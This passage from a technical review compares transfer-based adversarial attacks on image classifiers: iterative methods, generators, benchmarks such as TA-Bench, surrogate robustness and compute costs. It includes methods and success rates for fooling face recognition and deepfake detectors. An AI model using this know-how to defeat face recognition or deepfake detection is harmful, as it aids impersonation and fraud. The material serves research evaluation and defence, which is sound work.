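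MIM and DIM did much better on face recognition. In this task, the attacker alters a photograph of one person so that a network's similarity score between it and a photograph of another person exceeds a threshold. With ArcFace as the surrogate, ε at 16 and one person to impersonate, the success rates on four other face networks averaged 27% for MIM, 33% for DIM and 64% for C-GSP. MIM's rate on ImageNet classifiers was below 1%. Passing a threshold is evidently much easier than making the target class outscore 999 others, so a targeted success rate on one task doesn't apply to another.

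### What a label leaves out

C-GSP's label vector contains no visual information about the target class. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu, Peng and colleagues argue that this limits how well the attack transfers. In their view, a targeted perturbation implants features of the target class, and its success depends on the quality and number of those features. They found that the features in perturbations from C-GSP and its CLIP-guided successor were incomplete and too few.

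They blame the one-dimensional label vector, which they think loses fine visual detail and lets the generator overfit to the surrogate. Their own generator takes the target as a two-dimensional array instead. C-GSP copies one vector to every position, so its generator does get the same information about the top left corner as about the centre. But C-GSP's perturbations alone made other networks recognize the target class with fair confidence, so the label vector can't lose all of the class's appearance.

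### TA-Bench: many combinations, all untargeted

Yang and colleagues compared their own generator with others' attacks, as nearly every team in this literature does. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark meant to give every team the same code and settings. It contains more than 30 attacks, including MIM, DIM, CDA, TTP and C-GSP.

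It uses ten networks, each of which serves in turn as the surrogate and as a victim. They range from ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate. The test pictures are 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all ten networks classify correctly. In the main setting, ε is 8, half the usual value, and iterative attacks take 100 steps of size 1.

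TA-Bench scores an attack by the victim models' remaining accuracy on the altered pictures. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so the test is untargeted, even for attacks such as TTP that were designed to reach a particular class. A generator trained for "fire engine" has to move every picture towards that class, while an untargeted attack can push each picture into whichever wrong class is nearest. TA-Bench's ranking of generators and iterative attacks therefore doesn't show which of them reaches a chosen class more often.

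The benchmark is more useful for comparing the parts of an iterative attack. Li and colleagues tried the possible combinations of optimizers and image transformations with every surrogate. The best one combined a variant of momentum with random resizing and padding, shifting, random noise and the removal of random patches of the perturbation. It left the victims with an average accuracy of 42.42%, so it fooled them on 57.58% of the images.

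Replacing the momentum variant with plain MIM changed the accuracy to 42.46%. Nesterov momentum, another popular refinement, gave 42.45%. These later refinements to MIM thus made practically no difference once the attack also used several transformations. More transformations usually helped, but adding scaled copies to the best combination made it slightly worse, as did adding scaled copies and mixing in other photographs together.

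TA-Bench also tests the weak point in translation-invariant smoothing, which blurs a single gradient to avoid computing gradients for shifted pictures. Li and colleagues shifted the picture itself before computing each gradient and found this more effective than the blur. They drew one random transformation per step, so the change didn't multiply the computation.

Many tests feed altered pictures straight into a network, although a network in use normally resizes and crops its input first. With I-FGSM and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, restoring each victim network's usual resizing and cropping raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, which removes about an eighth of the attack's successes.

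### Targeted tests from ResNet-50 in 2026

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks in a shared framework for their February 2026 benchmark. They used the contest images at 224 by 224 pixels, an ε of 16 and 300 steps of size 1.6, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The victim models included three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended models.

The targeted results have no separate rows for MIM, DIM, FDA, GAP or CDA, but MIM is the default optimizer for most of the iterative attacks listed there. The listed attacks include TTP, Po+Trip, the Logit attack and several newer methods.

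*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* introduces a newer generator method, M3D, based on a bound on the attack's failure rate. A victim can miss the target only if the surrogate misses it or the two networks disagree about the picture. If the surrogate misses on 5% of pictures and they disagree on 30%, the victim misses on at most 35%. An attacker can't measure disagreement with an unknown victim, so M3D trains the generator against a bad case. Unlike TTP, which keeps its surrogate frozen, M3D trains two surrogates to disagree as much as possible while the generator learns perturbations that make both predict the target.

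The others optimize each picture separately:

- Clean feature mixup (CFM) randomly mixes features of ordinary photographs into the altered picture's features inside the surrogate. The perturbation has to reach the target despite this interference.
- Feature fine-tuning (FFT) takes a finished adversarial picture and adjusts it at a middle layer, strengthening features of the target class and weakening those of the original.
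- Everywhere divides the picture into small regions and attacks them together, so that a victim finds the target wherever it looks.
- L2T, short for "learning to transform", also changes the picture before computing each gradient, as DIM does. But it optimizes the choice of transformations as the attack proceeds, where DIM keeps drawing from the same kind.

L2T was built for untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues included it for reference. Their published averages combine the surrogate, the undefended victims and the defended ones. The last column below averages only the seven undefended networks other than ResNet-50.

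| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 6% |
| FFT | 97.3% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 9% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 15% |
| TTP | 71.1% | 71.8% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 30.5% | 37% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 48% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 54% |
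| M3D | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 62% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 78% |

L2T, a single-picture attack, scores highest, ahead of both generators. CFM and Everywhere also beat TTP on average, though TTP leads them on VGG-16. These results contradict the view that optimizing one picture at a time is inherently unable to produce strong targeted transfer. They don't show that the old baselines are strong, because L2T differs from DIM in much more than the number of steps.

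ViT, a plain transformer, was the hardest of these victims for every attack in the table. TTP fell from 71.8% on VGG-16 to 8.0% on ViT, a far steeper drop than L2T's. This would have been hard to predict from rates on convolutional victims, which make up nearly all of the 2021 results.

Over the same seven victims, the four targeted transformation attacks average 23% and the five untargeted ones 34%. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that targeted input transformations generally outperform untargeted ones. Only CFM's result supports their other claim, that attacks on internal features clearly beat attacks on the logits. They count Po+Trip as a feature attack, but it works on the logits, and both it and FFT scored below the Logit attack.

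Using several surrogates at once didn't guarantee transfer to transformers. The plain ensemble attack, which goes back to Liu and colleagues' 2016 study, hit the target on at least 98.9% of images on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but on less than 1% on each of the four transformers. The surrogates in the untargeted version of this test were all convolutional networks. If they were here too, the attack exploited something that convolutional networks share and transformers don't.

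### Why is the Logit attack so weak here?

When transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the Logit attack scored 22.8% in this benchmark and 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' own 2021 test, with the same ε and number of steps. On Inception-v3, it scored higher in this benchmark than in the 2021 test, at 19.4% compared with 9.4%. The strangest result is its 57.2% on ResNet-50, the network whose gradients it uses, because in other tests it hit the target on nearly every image there.

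The smaller step can't be the cause, since 300 steps of 1.6 add up to thirty times the budget. The surrogate is a more likely cause. The torchvision library has released new ResNet weights, trained with stronger augmentation, and Wang and colleagues recommend them because they make the networks more robust. If they followed their own advice, their ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the one from 2021 but different weights.

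TTP's results suggest the same thing. In 2021, TTP's generator made ResNet-50 output the target on 97% of images. Here it managed 71.1%, slightly less than on VGG-16, which would be odd if this ResNet-50 were its surrogate. The scores make sense if the benchmark used a generator trained on the old weights, so that the new ResNet-50 was another victim model. M3D also did slightly worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. The paper doesn't state the generators' surrogate separately, or which target classes they used. The choice of classes strongly affects a generator's score, so the order of TTP, M3D and the iterative attacks is less certain than the table suggests.

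New weights can't fully explain Logit's failure, because CFM, Everywhere and L2T all hit the target on more than 99% of images on the same network. The loss doesn't seem to be the cause either. The benchmark's version of *Logit Margin Matters* uses a different loss, but it scored 56.5% on ResNet-50 and was within two points of Logit on every ordinary victim. The two attacks probably share something that works badly with this surrogate, perhaps the way they transform the image.

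The Logit attack also transfers well when it succeeds on the surrogate. Its success rate on VGG-16 is 40% of its rate on the surrogate, compared with 6% for Wei and colleagues' attack on random crops, which hit the target on every image on ResNet-50. The benchmark's 15% for Logit therefore mostly reflects failures on the surrogate, and it is poor evidence that newer iterative attacks transfer three to five times as well.

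### Two editions of the same code

Results can differ widely between editions of the benchmark's software. The mid-2024 description of *TransferAttack*, an earlier edition, lists results that apparently come from ResNet-18 as the surrogate, on a different set of 1,000 images. In that edition, the Logit attack hit the target on 99.0% of images on its surrogate, so a basic error in the code is unlikely. The table gives the mean over the four undefended victims that both editions share, all of which are transformers.

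| Attack | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, targeted | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| FFT, targeted | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| TTP, targeted | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| ODI, targeted | 18.2% | 19.8% |
| CFM, targeted | 16.6% | 42.4% |
| MIM, untargeted | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| CDA, untargeted | 25.6% | 60.8% |

ODI draws the altered picture onto random three-dimensional objects before computing each gradient. It was slightly ahead of CFM in 2024 but had less than half CFM's rate in 2026. FFT beat Logit in the first edition and lost to it in the second. The largest reversal was between two of the old baselines. MIM led CDA by 4 points in 2024 but trailed it by 38 points in 2026.

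The untargeted CDA figures must depend on which trained generator the benchmark loaded. In 2024, CDA fooled even ResNet-18 on only 72.8% of images, so its generator was probably trained on another network. Shared code ensures that everyone runs the same attack, but researchers still choose the surrogate and the generator's weights, and here those choices determined which attack came first.

### Defended victims and one suspicious row

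Targeted attacks still fail almost completely against the benchmark's adversarially trained network. L2T, M3D and Everywhere each hit the target on 0.2% of images, and TTP did no better. Almost every attack also succeeded less than 4% of the time against three other defences: the purifying network NRP, a diffusion model that cleans the image first, and randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of the image.

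The denoiser that won the 2017 contest is the exception among the defences. Against it, L2T hit the target on 86.8% of images, M3D on 80.2% and TTP on 57.8%. All three did better than they did on average against undefended models, so this defence no longer appears to offer any protection.

C-GSP's 30% to 40% on adversarially trained networks comes from three networks trained on adversarial images made on other networks, a method from around the time of the 2017 contest. Naseer and colleagues had already found that some kinds of adversarial training stop targeted attacks much better than others, so this result need not contradict the near-zero rates. A column headed "adversarially trained" can refer to either the stronger or the weaker kinds of training.

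Only OPS, an untargeted transformation attack, stands out against the defences. It is listed with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, where no other attack exceeds 0.3%. Its listed rates are 36.3% on randomized smoothing, 48.8% on NRP and 39.1% on the diffusion defence. Yet its rates are only 19.7% on VGG-16 and 26.0% on MobileNet-v2, which have no defence.

These four defence rates look like untargeted results. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, even weak I-FGSM scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained network and most attacks score between 40% and 50%, presumably because that network mislabels many pictures even without an attack. Copying OPS's untargeted defence rates into the targeted table by mistake would explain the whole row. It would be unwise to treat OPS as a breakthrough against adversarial training until someone reruns the attack.

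### The old baselines inside new attacks

MIM and DIM now appear in results tables mostly as parts of other methods. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2025) present FTM, a newer form of feature mixing, in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*. They test FTM and CFM with momentum, translation-invariant smoothing and RDI, a version of DIM's random resizing that returns the picture to its original size. Their table lists these attacks as RDI-CFM and RDI-FTM, next to rows for DI and RDI without feature mixing. Other recent tables use labels such as CFM-DIM for the same kind of combination.

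In such a table, the row labelled "DI" or "DIM" differs from the DIM baseline in the 2021 TTP comparison. It also includes momentum and smoothing, and usually runs for hundreds of steps. The new method's gain is its improvement over that combination, which is harder to beat than 20 steps of DIM with cross-entropy.

Among the generator attacks, TTP likewise reused CDA's generator, and M3D adapted TTP's code. M3D beat TTP on all seven of the benchmark's undefended victims, by 17 to 30 points.

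## What the methods share and where they differ: knowledge, cost and settings

All of these attacks need a surrogate model, and none queries the victim model. They differ in what else the attacker needs and in whether most of the computing happens before or during the attack.

| Method | Use of the surrogate | Extra images | Labels for those images | Models trained per target class | Work per attacked image |
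|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, DIM | Output gradients, for every image | None | None | None | 10 to 20 steps by default |
| Logit | Output gradients, for every image | None | None | None | 300 steps |
| AA | Gradients from one inner layer, for every image | 20 photographs of the target class | Target class only | None | 10 steps |
| FDA, one layer | Gradients from one inner layer, for every image | ImageNet training images | Target class or not | One small classifier | 10 steps |
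| FDA(N)+xent | Gradients from several inner layers and the output, for every image | ImageNet training images | Target class or not | One small classifier per layer, up to five | 10 steps |
| GAP, CDA | Output gradients, during training only | Source pictures | None | One generator | One generator pass |
| TTP | Output gradients, during training only | 50,000 source pictures and 1,300 of the target class | Target class only | One generator | One generator pass |

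MIM, DIM, Logit, GAP and CDA all need a surrogate with an output for the target class. AA, FDA and TTP use images to represent the target, so in principle they can use a surrogate without such an output, though most of their tests used a surrogate with one.

### How many images repay a generator's training

Naseer and colleagues trained each TTP generator for 20 epochs on 50,000 source pictures. The surrogate therefore processes 20 × 50,000 = 1 million altered pictures per target class, or 2 million with the augmented copies. An iterative attack with 300 steps passes each image through the surrogate 300 times. Training one generator thus takes as many passes as attacking

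$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{300} \approx 3{,}300 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{300} \approx 6{,}700$$

images individually. With fewer images than that for a given target, the iterative attack is cheaper. With more, the generator is cheaper, because each further image costs it only one pass.

Zhao and colleagues report that 300 steps took about three seconds per image, in batches of 20 on a Tesla P100 graphics card. At that speed, attacking 3,300 to 6,700 images takes 2.8 to 5.6 hours.

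The number of targets matters as much as the number of images. The 1,000 contest images each have their own assigned target. Running 300 steps on all of them would take 50 minutes, while TTP would need a generator for every class on the list, at a million passes or more each. The ten-target ImageNet test has 499,500 altered images but needs only ten generators. Running 300 steps on every image would take 150 million passes, or more than 17 days on that card, while training TTP takes 10 to 20 million. At 20 steps per image, close to DIM's default, the iterative attack would need 10 million. The short default runs in the 2021 comparison therefore used about as much computing in total as TTP, even though they stopped far too early for targeted transfer.

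Counting passes probably understates the computation needed for training, because each training picture also has to go forwards and backwards through the generator. In Yang and colleagues' timings, one forward pass through a generator took 15 milliseconds and one step of the Logit attack took 13. A training pass would then take at least twice as long as an attack step, which raises the break-even point to at least 7,000 to 14,000 images. But timings depend heavily on the hardware and the batch size, and the published time for GAP's generator was far shorter. TTP also passes target photographs through the surrogate, but this need not add much computation. The surrogate is frozen and the photographs are not augmented, so the attacker could compute the 1,300 outputs once and store them.

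Other factors favour the generator. In the TTP ablation, a TTP generator trained for one epoch beat GAP and CDA generators trained for 20. One epoch takes only as many passes as running 300 steps of an iterative attack on 170 to 330 images. Many newer iterative attacks also compute several gradients per step. If an attack averages gradients over ten altered copies at every step, 300 steps take 3,000 passes per image, and the generator needs fewer total passes after 330 to 670 images.

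The methods also differ in memory use. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) measured speed and memory on a GTX 1080 card, with one image at a time. Generators were faster than FGSM and PGD and used less memory, since the gradient attacks have to store gradients. Generators have this advantage only after training, because training one requires gradients through two networks.

FDA requires both training classifiers in advance and optimizing each image step by step. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each of their later classifiers on about half a million pictures, so five layers require about 2.5 million training examples per target class. Extracting the features for this training requires no gradients through the surrogate, and one pass per picture could supply features for all five layers.

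Sharing a generator between classes reduces the training needed per class. Generators guided by a picture of the target, such as GAKer from *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024), can target a class they never trained on, using one picture and no further training. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* compares GAKer with its own picture-guided generator, CD-MTA, on 800 ImageNet classes left out of training. With DenseNet-121 as the source model and ResNet-50 as the victim, CD-MTA hit the target on 44.1% of images and GAKer on 23.1%. C-GSP, which takes only a class label, reached 0.06%. CD-MTA also trained about three times as fast as earlier methods.

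### The surrogate's own training

The choice of surrogate can change a result more than the choice of attack. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran Zhao and colleagues' 300-step attack on ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. One surrogate was trained normally, and the others were adversarially trained against changes up to a given $L_2$ norm.

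The researchers call a network trained with a norm of 0.1 "slightly robust". With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of this size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image moves each value by about a fifteenth of a unit on the 0-to-255 scale. This limit applies only to the surrogate's training, and the attack still used an ε of 16.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and used each class as the target once. The table gives some of the targeted success rates. The last victim model is CLIP, used as a classifier.

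| Loss | Norm in surrogate's training | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 (ordinary) | 9.6% | 10.6% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 59.4% | 50.8% | 78.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 69.3% | 58.2% | 69.9% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Logit | 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit | 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
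| Logit | 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On VGG-16, switching from cross-entropy to the Logit loss raised success by 30 points. Keeping cross-entropy but switching to the slightly robust surrogate raised it by 50. The surrogate's training also affects which loss is better. With a surrogate trained at a norm of 1, cross-entropy beat Logit on seven of the eight convolutional victims, but Logit still did better on ViT and CLIP.

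A more robust surrogate doesn't always improve transfer. With the Logit loss, success on convolutional victims peaked at an adversarial training norm of about 0.1 and then fell substantially, while attacks on the two transformers in the table succeeded more often with the more robust surrogate. Attacks from the ordinary surrogate didn't transfer to adversarially trained victims, but success on those victims rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

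Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to features that networks share. Very small changes can manipulate some of the features that an ordinary network uses. After slight adversarial training, a network's features may overlap with those of many other networks. Stronger training may make it stop using fragile features that ordinary victim networks still use.

To test this, they altered 990 pictures to match the surrogate's features for each of ten target photographs, using the layer just before the output. This is AA's loss applied near the end of the network. They then measured the cosine similarity between the altered picture's features and the target photograph's in each victim model. On VGG-16, the similarity was 0.33 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 at a norm of 0.1 and 0.33 at a norm of 5. On ViT, it was 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. The similarities rise and fall roughly with the success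 rates, which supports the explanation, but this correlation can't show that shared features cause the transfer.

The same study allows a partial comparison of FDA(N)+xent with a long Logit run at ε = 16. Springer and colleagues copied FDA's published rates instead of rerunning it, because attacking all 1,000 classes would have required thousands of extra models. From an ordinary ResNet-50, Logit reaches 77.9% on DenseNet-121 against FDA's 57.9%, and 40.0% on VGG-16 against FDA's 43.5%. Both reach 22.9% on MobileNet-v2. The two methods were tested on different images, and FDA ran for only ten steps.

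Every surrogate in this study was a ResNet-50. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, covered more architectures, but only with untargeted attacks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. Their main transfer test used four small architectures, including one transformer, as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims. They altered 2,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 with a momentum attack that combines gradients from copies of each image at 20 brightness levels. The table gives the victims' accuracy on the altered images, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

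| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by a further 6 points on ordinary victims and 35 points on adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives different networks similar features and therefore a shared weakness. Results for the two kinds of victim shouldn't be compared directly, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images as well. The study also included only one adversarially trained version of each architecture, so it can't show whether milder adversarial training would have worked better against ordinary victims.

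Neither study trained a generator against a robust surrogate, so it's unclear whether GAP, CDA or TTP would gain as much from one as the iterative attacks do. The iterative attacks might also gain more with different settings. Springer and colleagues used random resizing throughout, and Jiang and Chen found that resizing can reduce transfer from adversarially trained surrogates.

### Averages can hide strong pairs

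A low average over many surrogates doesn't show that a victim is safe, because a few surrogates may work much better than the rest. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They used 60 networks that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated, built by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and victim for each attack.

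AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, and a version of the C&W attack were each used to make detectors accept 2,000 manipulated images as real, with ε at 8. The C&W version averages over ten randomly rotated, shifted, scaled and noisy copies of the image at each step. Averaged over surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and the C&W version 19.52%.

The researchers then counted an image as a success if any eligible surrogate produced a version that fooled the victim. They excluded surrogates that shared the victim's architecture or had trained on all the same kinds of fakes. Even so, success rose to 64.48% with both attacks combined. This is an upper bound, because an attacker who gets no feedback from the victim can't know which version will work.

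Part of the increase comes from the number of attempts. These rules leave 30 or 40 surrogates per victim, so each image has 60 or 80 altered versions. If ten attempts each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 65% of the time, even though no surrogate was better than another.

Comparisons that hold the detectors' other properties fixed give better evidence of strong pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

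| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | C&W version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

So the kind of similarity that matters most depends on the attack. Describing a surrogate and a victim only by their architectures leaves out two properties that mattered more than architecture for the C&W version.

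The success rates against detectors are weak evidence about attacks on ImageNet, because a detector has only two classes and any wrong answer is also the target. Averages can mislead on ImageNet too. In the 2026 benchmark, TTP does much worse on ViT than on VGG-16, which its average doesn't show.

### What a comparison should fix or report

The table lists the settings that most need to be the same for every attack, or at least stated.

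| Setting | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Success at several step counts, until it levels off | Po+Trip beat cross-entropy at 20 steps and lost at 100 |
| Loss | The exact formula and any temperature | A temperature of 5 raised cross-entropy from 42.7% to 77.8% |
| ε | Results for at least two budgets | TTP led Logit on DenseNet-121 at 16 and trailed at 8 |
| Targets | How they were chosen, with the same ones for every attack | CDA lost more than 10 points when ten target classes became a hundred |
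| Similarity | Every pair separately, including unrelated architectures and training | Attacks on familiar network families hid Logit's advantage |
| Weights | The exact version of each network and generator | CDA went from behind MIM to far ahead between two editions of one benchmark |
| Image files | The format, and success after saving and reloading | A real attacker usually has to submit a file |
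| Computing cost | Training time, time per image, passes per step and hardware | Two attacks with 300 steps can differ tenfold in cost |

The newer ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend make the test more current, but the results can't be compared directly with older ones, so it would help to report success rates with both the old and the new weights. Success rates against the same victim model can also differ widely between papers. For transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, with the Logit loss, 300 steps and an ε of 16, Zhao and colleagues report 9.4% and Springer and colleagues report 43.6%. The images and targets also differed, but different weights could plausibly explain much of the gap.

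Wang and colleagues also advise saving altered images as PNG or JPEG files before testing them, because several studies tested images with fractional pixel values that ordinary files can't store. Saving as PNG only requires rounding each value to a whole number, which changes it by at most half a unit and can't push it past an ε of 16, but JPEG compression discards fine detail and can move values beyond that limit. Naseer and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence, so a paper that saves its images as JPEG should state the quality setting.

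Zhao and colleagues call for a broader discussion of the resources attacks require, covering training time, attack time, hardware and the amount of data. Wang and colleagues likewise ask for the amount of computation each attack uses, because many recent methods improve transfer by evaluating several copies of the image at each step.

Giving every attack identical settings isn't always fair. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial cloud services, set the C&W attack's confidence margin to zero because the other attacks had no such setting. It notes that a real attacker might prefer a larger margin, and that its conclusions about the attacks apply only to the settings it used. It is better to tune each method with similar effort, on networks that aren't used in the final test, and publish the settings.

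### Should iterative attacks and generators be compared at all?

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks across categories can mislead. They classify MIM as a gradient method, DIM as an input transformation, Logit as an objective function and TTP as a generator. A single attack can combine these categories. For example, DIM normally includes MIM's momentum, and the Logit loss works with both. They therefore recommend comparing attacks mainly within a category and testing how well methods from different categories combine.

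In their untargeted results, MaskBlock, which hides parts of the picture before computing each gradient, averages 41.8% across the benchmark's networks. This is higher than MIM's 38.3% but lower than the 49.6% of DIM, an older transformation method. A new transformation tested only against MIM can therefore look like an improvement even if it performs worse than older transformations.

Comparing across categories is still worthwhile. Someone defending a classifier needs to know the strongest attack, whatever its category, and an attacker has to decide whether to train a generator or optimize each image. Testing claims that single-image attacks have an inherent limit also requires comparing them with generators. A generator and a 300-step attack are alternatives because each can produce the finished image on its own, unlike momentum or random resizing.

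A comparison of iterative and generator-based attacks should use the same surrogate, victims, images and targets for both, and let the iterative attack run until its success rate levels off. It should also state how many images and target classes the attacker needs to cover. For 1,000 images with 1,000 different targets, training a separate generator for each class makes little sense. For 50,000 images with one target, the generator is likely to need less compute overall, even if each training pass takes several times as much as an attack step.
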